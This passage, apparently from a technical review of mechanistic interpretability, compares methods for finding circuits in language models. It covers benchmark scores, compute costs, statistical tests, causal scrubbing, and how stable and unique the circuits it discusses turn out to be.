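Even 0.83 is a substantial change, more than the 0.69 for Li and Janson's classifier when it can no longer distinguish its two inputs. After 20 steps the model still produced partly sensible text, but a divergence of 25.3 means it had almost entirely stopped predicting what the original model predicts. By a strict reading of the rule, the pieces marked unimportant matter in some combinations.

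Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily the goal, partly because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that normally never all act in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 pieces of a model each change a logit by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Switching each one off with a probability of one half typically changes the logit by about 0.05. An adversary that switches off only the pieces that raise the logit would lower it by 5, even if every piece were irrelevant to the model's normal behaviour.

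They limit this by making the adversary use the same r for a piece across a whole batch of texts, so it cannot tailor its choices to chance features of a single text. This makes the test fairer, but it is still unclear how many steps a good decomposition should withstand. With too few, the test may miss components that cancel each other out, and with too many, it may penalize a decomposition for noise. The results also come from one small model, and the rule may be harder to satisfy with fixed components such as attention heads, because training cannot reshape them to separate their effects more.

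Even after a model is decomposed in this way, a mask can again find a small set of pieces that works only because the removed pieces happen to cancel, if the researcher removes everything outside the circuit at once. One reply to the replication reported similar results when pruning circuits made of these pieces.

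## How do the methods compare on the same tasks, and what do they cost?

Studies of single methods rarely use the same tasks, replacement values and measure of faithfulness, so their scores are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardises these choices. Researchers upload circuits, or importance scores that can be turned into circuits, and the organisers test them all in the same way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports the results of a competition based on it.

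### Tasks and models

The part of the benchmark that concerns circuits covers four kinds of task:

| Task | What the model has to do | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Complete a sentence with the name that occurs once | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter of an answer already stated in the prompt, such as an object's colour | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
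| ARC | Answer grade-school science questions with four options | Gemma and Llama (easy set), Llama (hard set) |

This gives 12 pairs of task and model, counting addition and subtraction separately. Mueller and colleagues included a pair only if the model answered at least 75 per cent of the prompts correctly. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual input, which supplies the values for everything outside the circuit. The final scores come from hidden prompts, and the hidden IOI prompts contain names and objects that are not in the public data.

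The amount of data varies widely between tasks. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 hidden test prompts, while the multiple-choice task has 110 training prompts and 50 hidden test prompts. With 50 test prompts, a measured accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences on that task mean little.

### Two scores from one curve

The organisers test circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model. They measure size in connections, and keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. For each size they calculate faithfulness as a ratio, which is 0 for the empty model and 1 for the full one. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and the benchmark's two scores are areas on that plot:

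- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model.

CPR suits a search for components that help performance, and CMD suits a search for everything that affects it. The toy model, L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e, shows how the two aims conflict. Its path-averaged slopes were 3 for d, 2 for c, 0.5 each for a and b, and −3 for e. A researcher can add components to the circuit from the most positive score to the most negative, or from the largest score to the smallest regardless of sign:

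| Components kept | Faithfulness, adding d, c, a, b, e | Faithfulness, adding d, e, c, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | **1.43** | **0.63** |
| **CMD** | **0.63** | **0.37** |

The same importance scores therefore give a better CPR if the researcher leaves e until last, and a better CMD if e goes in early. A simple inequality connects the two scores for any one set of circuits:

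**CMD ≥ |CPR − 1|**

It holds because in CPR, faithfulness above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset faithfulness below 1 at others, while in CMD both worsen a circuit's score.

A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. Arora and colleagues explain that its circuits have almost no faithfulness up to half the model's size, and the full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. The area under a straight line between those two points is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The corresponding CMD is 0.75, and random rankings in the competition had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

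### Ablation, gradients and masks in 2025

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table compares some of them with older methods on the pairs where Arad and colleagues report the most results. All of these methods score connections rather than whole components. The "known circuit" column comes from InterpBench, a model built to contain a known circuit. Higher scores are better in that column, and a random ranking scored 0.44.

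| Method | Known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each connection | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| The same with mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| The same with optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Path-averaged slopes | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
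| Edge Pruning started from those slopes | – | 0.03 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of three slope methods and that mask | – | 0.03 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

By the inequality, circuits with a CPR of 1.85 must have a CMD of at least 0.85, but the table gives 0.03. As in the toy model, the two columns must therefore come from different circuits built from the same scores, so neither column measures the circuits in the other.

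CMD barely separates the better methods on GPT-2 because they all score close to 0, but CPR separates them more clearly. Measuring the actual effect of removing each connection beats every plain gradient method on GPT-2 but falls behind path-averaged gradients on both Qwen tasks, so exact measurements of single removals don't guarantee a better circuit.

Training a mask after computing slopes raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.37 on GPT-2, but only from 1.63 to 1.71 on IOI in Qwen, and not at all on multiple choice. Combining methods gave the highest CPR in all three columns. Another team got some of the best CMD scores by discarding connections whose importance changed sign from one sample of prompts to another. This supports the idea that some apparent importance is noise, but the team's method did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple choice in Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

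The methods rank differently on the small artificial model whose circuit is known. Attribution patching with mean values recovered that circuit better than attribution patching with counterfactual values, although it did much worse on GPT-2 by either score. Path-averaged slopes had the lowest known-circuit score in the table but some of the highest CPR scores. One small artificial model is weak evidence about real ones, but this is the only column in the table where the right answer is known, and the benchmark's main scores do not predict the results in it.

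### Matryoshka attribution on the leaderboard

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution, which trains one ranking of components for all circuit sizes, led the benchmark's official leaderboard. It scored 5.6 on average, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and beat the runner-up on every pair of task and model, by 46 to 343 per cent. Because the leaderboard uses hidden prompts, it is a more independent check than the rest of their comparisons, for which they tuned and ran the competing methods themselves on public prompts.

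A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits raised the logit difference above the empty model's by 5.6 times as much as the full model did, so they favored the correct answer far more strongly. A circuit in the toy model cannot score above 2, because leaving out e is the only way to beat the full model. A real model has many components and connections that work against the correct answer, and a ranking trained to maximize the logit difference puts them last.

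A circuit can outperform the full model without behaving like it. By the inequality, circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 have an average CMD of at least 4.6, which is about six times as far from the full model as a random ranking. This isn't a flaw if the method is meant to find the components that push towards the answer, but it means that a CPR of 5.6 doesn't show that the circuits explain the model nearly three times as well as the runner-up's.

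Arora and colleagues also trained the method with other objectives, on ten tasks and with whole heads and MLP blocks as components. The model was Llama 3.1 8B on all but one task:

| Trained to | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Give the right answer a high probability | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Match the full model's output (KL divergence) | 0.98 | 0.52 |
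| Keep faithfulness close to 1 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

When Matryoshka attribution is trained to match the full model, its CPR falls to about 1, as it should. Its compactness, which depends on how often the circuits prefer the right answer, does not change. Much of the method's lead in CPR therefore comes from training on the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Some of the lead has another source, because Arora and colleagues also trained Edge Pruning to maximize the logit difference, and its CPR averaged 2.53 on the validation prompts, against 6.59 for Matryoshka attribution.

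When the components were heads and MLP blocks, the method's average CPR was 1.33 with the learning turned off, compared with 2.06 for the full method and about 1.3 for path-averaged slopes. Most of the gain over slopes therefore comes from updating the ranking during training, so that each component is measured alongside the ones already near the top.

### What compactness adds

Arora and colleagues make two criticisms of CPR. Because a logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at one circuit size can hide poor faithfulness at another. CPR also depends mostly on large circuits, because the nine sizes roughly double at each step but the area is calculated on a linear scale.

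Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original answer above the counterfactual one. It then averages accuracy over the logarithm of circuit size, so each tenfold range of sizes has equal weight:

| Range of circuit sizes | Weight in CPR | Weight in compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 0.9% | 33% |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 9% | 33% |
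| 10 to 100 per cent | 90% | 33% |

The choice of score changes the winner. These are averages over all 12 pairs for methods that rank connections, on the validation prompts:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Path-averaged slopes | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka attribution, small circuits drawn more often | 6.29 | 0.92 |

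Path-averaged slopes rank last on CPR but first on compactness, so a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand has little reason to choose standard Matryoshka attribution over them. Sampling small circuits more often while training Matryoshka attribution removes almost all of the difference in compactness and lowers its CPR only slightly.

Compactness is the same whether a circuit's margin is tiny or large, so it misses partial effects that a logit difference would reveal. It also doesn't measure how closely the circuit resembles the full model. In the toy model, circuits with L = 6 and L = 3 count as equally accurate.

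### Which components the methods disagree about

Arora and colleagues compared how different methods ranked the same attention heads and MLP blocks. The weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with Matryoshka attribution about heads but clearly disagreed with it about MLP blocks. The stronger methods, including real ablation and the older learned masks, produced rankings closer to those of Matryoshka attribution. It is therefore safer to use a low-compute gradient estimate to rank heads than to rank MLP blocks.

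The methods don't agree about every head. On IOI in GPT-2, Matryoshka attribution and the older masks scored head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) high, but path-averaged slopes and single ablations ranked it among the lowest. This head is part of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Backup heads and opposing heads could both cause this kind of disagreement. Nearly all the methods ranked head 11.2 low, although Wang and colleagues had identified it as a backup, so methods that agree with each other don't always match the published circuit.

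The choice of replacement value also affects the comparison. When Arora and colleagues trained and tested with zeros instead of counterfactual values, Matryoshka attribution still did well, but some of the strongest gradient methods did much worse.

### How many runs each method takes

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. On a single prompt, testing combinations of them by hard ablation takes this many runs:

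| What is removed | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 |
| Each pair of heads | 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 |
| Each group of three | 487,344 |
| Every subset | 2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁴³ |

At a billion runs a second, testing every subset would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. In larger models, even testing small combinations takes many runs. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million connections, so ablating each one separately would take 3.9 million runs per prompt, and ablating every pair would take about 7.5 trillion.

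Gradient methods avoid this growth because one backward pass gives a slope for every component. Attribution patching needs one backward pass per pair of prompts, and a path average with 10 points needs 10. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs. With the runs on the original and counterfactual prompts included, attribution patching takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs per pair, whether the model has 144 heads or 1,024.

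Training a mask also gives a slope for every component from each backward pass, but it needs a new pass at every step. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution for 500 steps on heads and MLP blocks, with one pair of prompts per step. Each step includes a run on the counterfactual prompt, a run of the masked model and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as four runs. The full training therefore takes about 2,000 runs' worth of computation, the same as ablating each of GPT-2's heads on 14 prompts. Testing every pair of heads on a single prompt takes five times as much.

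The older masks used 3,000 steps, which took as much compute as about 12,000 runs, or as ablating each head separately on 83 prompts. A mask therefore takes more compute than hard ablation of each head on a handful of prompts, but less than on hundreds.

The older masks need much more training when a researcher wants circuits of many sizes, because each size needs its own run. Arora and colleagues put the total at about 50 times that of Matryoshka attribution. Eight or nine runs of 3,000 steps take 24,000 to 27,000 steps, which is 48 to 54 times the 500 steps Matryoshka attribution takes. The ratio is this large because there are many sizes and each mask trains for six times as long. For connections, Matryoshka attribution and Edge Pruning both took 5,000 steps, so covering nine sizes with Edge Pruning would take only nine times as many steps.

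The extra training improved the older masks. With a separate mask for each size, their average CPR on the test prompts rose to about 1.85, compared with 2.06 for Matryoshka attribution.

The table puts cost and results together for whole heads and MLP blocks. The scores are averages over the 12 pairs on the validation prompts, and the passes are those used for one task:

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness | Settings to tune |
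|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one component at a time | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 | None |
| Restoring one component at a time | 63,000–144,000 forward | 0.28 | 0.06 | None |
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 | None |
| Path-averaged slopes, 10 points | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 | Number of points |
| Hard concrete mask, one size | 3,000 backward | 1.35 | 0.36 | Learning rate, target size |
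| Annealed sigmoid mask, one size | 3,000 backward | 1.48 | 0.31 | Learning rate, penalty, temperatures |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 | Learning rate, how to draw sizes |

Restoring one component at a time did barely better than a random ranking, probably because a single restored component can do little while everything it depends on is still missing. Removing components one at a time did much better, but it took the most compute and scored below path-averaged slopes on both measures. Averaging the slopes over 30 points along the path instead of 10 tripled the compute and left CPR at 1.29.

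Matryoshka attribution also used fewer backward passes than the 10-point path average, because it needs one per pair of prompts instead of 10. The two methods score almost the same on compactness, so Matryoshka attribution's advantage is again mainly in CPR. Training it ten times longer raised CPR from 2.06 to 2.30 and compactness from 0.48 to 0.50.

### Tuning and the researcher's time

The passes in the table cover one training run with settings already chosen. Trying five learning rates and five penalties for an older mask takes 25 runs and 75,000 steps, which is more than the difference between any two trained methods in the table. Matryoshka attribution has no penalty to set, so trying five learning rates takes 2,500 steps. Repeating a method to check its stability multiplies the computation again. Causal head gating, for example, takes three fits per random seed, so Nam and colleagues,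 who used 10 seeds, needed 30 fits for each task and model.

Poor settings can make a mask useless without any obvious sign of failure. In one test, Arora and colleagues used Matryoshka attribution to look for MLP neurons in Llama that earlier interventions had shown to matter for addition and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. The method ranked these neurons no better than chance when a small constant in the Adam optimizer was at its default of 10⁻⁸, but very highly when the constant was 0.01. At the default, the size of a component's effect has little influence on Adam's steps. A researcher who didn't already know which neurons mattered would have had to notice the problem from the scores alone.

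Random seeds mattered less on average. Three seeds gave an average CPR of 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. But on the hard science questions, the seed used for the main results gave 2.99, while the three seeds averaged 2.50, so the result of one run can be unrepresentative on a given task.

Hard ablation needs none of this tuning, and a researcher can start with a few lines of code and a handful of prompts. Most of the work is choosing the replacement value, deciding which groups of components to test together and interpreting the results. With a mask, gradient descent chooses the groups, but the researcher needs separate prompts for training, tuning and testing, which is awkward when prompts are scarce. On the multiple-choice task, 500 training steps go through the 110 training prompts more than four times, and only 50 prompts remain for choosing the settings.

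Writing counterfactual inputs can take longer than any of the computation. Every method in the benchmark uses them, but Mueller and colleagues supplied them in advance, so the scores and passes above don't reflect the time spent writing them. Zero ablation, mean ablation and causal head gating don't need matched pairs of inputs, so they avoid this work.

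## Do the components found hold up under further tests?

Benchmark scores rank circuits against each other but set no standard for a circuit to meet. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three standards. A circuit should do the task as well as the full model, the model should lose the ability without the circuit, and the circuit should contain no redundant connections. They turn these into statistical tests and apply them to six circuits from earlier research.

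### Three strict tests

Each test has a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the test rejects only when the data would be improbable if the claim were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the requirement, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts | The full model on the same prompts |
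| Independence | The score of the model without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's score | The same scores, paired at random |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless one does, over 90 per cent of the time | Connections on random paths added to the circuit |

The minimality test needs examples of useless connections, but nobody knows in advance which connections are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from the model's input to its output, assume the path does nothing for the task, and remove one of the connections it added. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit.

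Two of the six circuits are synthetic and belong to transformers that Tracr compiled from known programs, one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens and one that reverses a sequence. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation, come from much smaller transformers.

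| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion (synthetic) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversal (synthetic) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits are correct by construction, so their results support the tests. Some of the discovered circuits' failures matter more than others. The equivalence test counts how often a circuit's logit difference exceeds the model's, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass.

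The minimality failures are more informative because Shi and colleagues then removed the least important connections. The Greater-Than circuit stayed equally faithful after losing about half of its connections, and the IOI circuit changed little after losing about a fifth. The docstring circuit had passed the minimality test, but they could remove a few of its connections without harm too. The random connections added to it for comparison had almost no effect, so even a connection with a tiny effect looked necessary.

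Circuits also pass more easily with less data, because a small sample rarely gives strong enough evidence to reject them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a bad circuit.

### Comparisons with random circuits

Two tests are more lenient and reverse the burden of proof. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is not clearly better than a random one, so a circuit passes if the test rejects that hypothesis.

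The null hypothesis for *sufficiency* is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues build 100 random circuits of a chosen size from paths that run from input to output. To pass at their 5 per cent significance level, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed when the random circuits had 90 per cent of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits passed when they had 30 per cent.

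Beating a random circuit is not very impressive, even when the random circuit contains most of the model, because it can still easily lack connections the task needs. If a task needed 100 particular connections and a random circuit included each with a probability of 0.9, it would include all of them only about 3 times in 100,000. The result does show that the published circuits are better than arbitrary subsets.

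The null hypothesis for *partial necessity* is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time. All four discovered circuits passed this test when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could include parts of the discovered circuit.

Removing the entire model sometimes did less damage than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This happened when the removed components were given counterfactual values, but not when they were set to zero. The toy model, L = 2c + min(1, a + b) + 3d − 3e, shows how this is possible. The full model has L = 3. Removing c and d leaves L = 1 − 3 = −2, a drop of 5, while removing everything leaves L = 0, a drop of only 3.

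### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which connections belong to a circuit, but not what information they carry. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) introduced *causal scrubbing* to test both. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which components matter and which feature of the input each one responds to. If the hypothesis is right, certain activations can be swapped between prompts without hurting performance, so the researcher swaps them and measures how much performance falls.

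Suppose the hypothesis is that a head signals only which name occurs twice. Its output on a prompt that repeats "John" should then be interchangeable with its output on any other prompt that repeats "John". If the head also signals where the name occurs, swapping outputs between prompts with different word orders will give later layers the wrong position, and the model will do worse. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, its output should be replaceable with its output on any prompt in the dataset.

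To apply this to the toy model, suppose a and b always output 1, while c outputs 1 on a random half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Components d and e always match each other and also output 1 on half the prompts, independently of c. The full model's L is then 2c + 1.

The hypothesis that only d matters allows the other four components to take their values from another random prompt. Writing c′ and e′ for the new values, L changes by

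**2(c′ − c) + 3(d − e′)**

The average squared change is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, so the test rejects the hypothesis. A circuit containing only d had passed simple sufficiency and necessity checks on the original prompt, so scrubbing on varied prompts catches a mistake that those checks miss.

The hypothesis that only c matters is harder to judge. If a, b, d and e all take their values from the same other prompt, d and e still cancel and L never changes, so the hypothesis passes even though removing e alone from the full model would change L whenever e outputs 1. If d and e take their values from different prompts, L rises by 3 a quarter of the time, falls by 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same. We would then reject the hypothesis if we compared L prompt by prompt, but not if we compared only its average, because the rises and falls cancel out.

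Causal scrubbing also can't reject a hypothesis for including too much. The claim that every component matters and responds to every detail of the input allows no swaps, so it always passes. A failed test shows that something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant does affect the output. But a hypothesis can pass even if a simpler one would too, or if the swapped components have effects that cancel out.

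### Variation from one input to the next

Researchers usually identify a task's circuit from effects averaged over many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these effects vary between prompts. They computed the exact effect of replacing each connection's value in GPT-2 small for each prompt in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they instead estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

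Averaging reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.10 and 0.11, and each effect has a standard deviation of half its mean. If the effects vary independently, averages over 100 prompts will put the two connections in the wrong order about 9 per cent of the time. If the standard deviations equal the means, this rises to 25 per cent. When the cutoff lies between the two, a small error in the averages can change which one enters the circuit.

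To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The average was 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72 per cent of their connections. The overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers instead generated new prompts of the same kind or reworded the existing ones.

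The choice of search settings could matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of integrated gradients found circuits for the Greater-Than task with 28 and 10 connections, only 3 of which were shared. The circuits gave different answers from the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts respectively, so their performance gave almost no reason to prefer either one. Part of the mismatch comes from their sizes, since 18 of the larger circuit's connections would be unshared even if it contained the whole smaller circuit.

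On IOI, the circuits in the same model had only 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts. The instability of circuits that match the model this poorly is weak evidence that more accurate circuits are unstable too. Méloux and colleagues suggest routinely reporting the overlap between circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

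### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also tests whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is *consistent* if most of the same components matter on different examples of a task, and *specific* if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others. The study covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

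It first finds a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. With integrated gradients, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons. Even 3.9 per cent is far above chance, because practically no neuron would appear in half of the circuits if each circuit were a random tenth of the neurons.

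The study then removed the circuits and measured necessity as the accuracy lost, minus the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and type, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without another task's circuit. The second search method, relevance patching, also uses gradients but changes how they pass backwards through the network.

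| Components | Search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

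Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. The main experiments used zero ablation. Replacing activations with their means over counterfactual inputs instead changed the results little, so this contrast does not depend on using zeros.

The larger components have low specificity because the circuits include many MLP blocks, and removing so many would damage nearly any task. In the two Gemma models, integrated gradients found circuits made up of 93.5 and 98.5 per cent MLP blocks. Each model has only 26 such blocks, and a circuit with a tenth of the components has room for almost all of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

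Addition was an exception because the heads and MLP blocks in its circuit but not in another task's were highly specific to it. Removing them eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of its accuracy on the other tasks.

The search method also strongly affected which circuits were found. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. A large overlap between tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

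A circuit shared across IOI examples can leave out the features that select the right name. In Gemma-2-2B, the study found 256 sparse autoencoder features that were important in at least half of the IOI examples. Removing them left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own most important features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. The study concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

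### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search may not find a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this by training networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has 18 connections between neurons, so there are at most 2¹⁸ (262,144) sets of connections to keep. Many circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly.

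The explanations of what the neurons computed were not unique either. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by giving groups of neurons the values they had on other inputs and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several groups of neurons, so stronger tests that swap activations don't guarantee a unique explanation.

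XOR makes multiple answers especially likely, though, because it has only four possible inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1. That allows only 16 patterns of outputs for 262,144 sets of connections, so many sets must share a pattern. A language task with thousands of varied prompts can rule out far more candidates.

However, testing more inputs does not always show which circuit best matches the network. A later study enumerated circuits in a similarly small XOR network and tested them on noisy inputs and on values far outside the training range. When the network had learned XOR without noise, one circuit matched it better on the noisy inputs and another matched it better on the distant ones. Training had done little to constrain the network away from the four standard inputs, so the extra tests mostly compared the circuits on behaviour unrelated to XOR.

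Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The overlap between the two models' groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between their ten highest-scoring attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores.

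Tied scores can make the heads selected in two models overlap only because of how the heads are numbered. In the extreme case where all 1,024 heads in each model had the same score, a rule that always took the lowest-numbered heads would select the same ten in both. Two random selections of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

The two models were trained separately, so their circuits may actually differ. The experiment shows that the measured similarity depends on the comparison, but it doesn't show that either model contains several circuits for the task. Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and they got the same order when they repeated the search for the most compact circuit.

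In the sparse model, some components also appeared to be specific to proofs that need two rules, such as joining p and q with "and" and then using the result in an "or" statement. Removing the components found only in the circuits for these proofs reduced accuracy on two-rule proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs.

### Which failures come from the search?

A failure comes from the search if a better search of the same model would remove it. The redundant connections in the IOI and Greater-Than circuits are an example, since smaller circuits worked about as well. Estimation noise and arbitrary tie-breaking are also search problems. More prompts and exact measurements can reduce the noise, and reporting tied heads together avoids having to choose between them.

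The multiple XOR circuits have a different cause, because they were found by complete enumeration, which leaves no better candidate unexamined. Requiring a small circuit to reproduce the output is too weak a test to identify just one. Stricter requirements, such as surviving adversarial ablation, can rule out some candidates but cannot distinguish between interchangeable components such as a and b in the toy model.

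The independence failures could arise because a circuit leaves out a few important connections or because the model spreads its backups across many components. In the first case, adding the missing connections to the IOI circuit would leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. In the second, the circuit would have to keep growing until it was no longer small. Shi and colleagues did not test which of these happens.

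Low specificity counts against the idea that each task has its own small circuit, at least when the components are whole MLP blocks. These blocks contribute to many tasks, and a more accurate search would not change that. The inconsistency of neurons is harder to interpret. The model may use different neurons on different prompts, in which case each prompt could have a small circuit even though the task as a whole does not. But the inconsistency may also come from noise, because the study relied on gradient estimates for single prompts, which Méloux and colleagues found to be very noisy. Exact measurements could separate the two explanations, but ablating each of Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 MLP neurons on 1,000 prompts would take about 240 million runs for a single task.

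## Which method suits searching for a hypothesis, and which suits testing one?

A circuit that changes from run to run is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to report it as a finding, but a smaller one for a researcher who only needs a list of components to examine next. Searching means looking through many components for candidates, while testing means checking a specific claim about a few of them. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for science in general, between generating hypotheses from existing observations and testing them on new ones.

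False leads are acceptable in a search because a later test should remove them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives an example from Pythia 1B, which had to recall the city paired with a name. The study picked five heads that attended to the right city, but ablation showed that they hurt performance on the task. These heads attended mainly to the start of the text. After excluding heads of that kind, the study picked five more, and ablating them had no effect. Ruling out both sets took only a few ablations, but it would have been wrong to conclude from attention alone that they helped with the task.

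To test a hypothesis, a researcher must state a falsifiable prediction before seeing the result. For example, "ablating these five heads does more damage than ablating 95 per cent of similar sets" could easily be false, whereas "some of these heads matter" is very hard to refute. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes how to record such a prediction and the planned analysis in a time-stamped document, so that readers can tell which choices came before the data.

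In a search, missing a component that matters is worse than including one that doesn't, because no later test corrects the omission. In the toy model, a researcher who tested only the components with large slopes would never find out that a and b matter together.

### Why a mask's training score is not a test

Training selects the mask that scores best on the training prompts, so a good score on those prompts is expected, and some of it is luck. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters, but the estimate of each head's effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A mask that keeps every head with a positive estimate keeps about 72 heads, with an average estimate of 0.8, for an apparent total benefit of about 57. Its expected benefit on new prompts is zero. Real errors are not independent and real effects do not add up this simply, but chance can raise a learned mask's training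 score in the same way.

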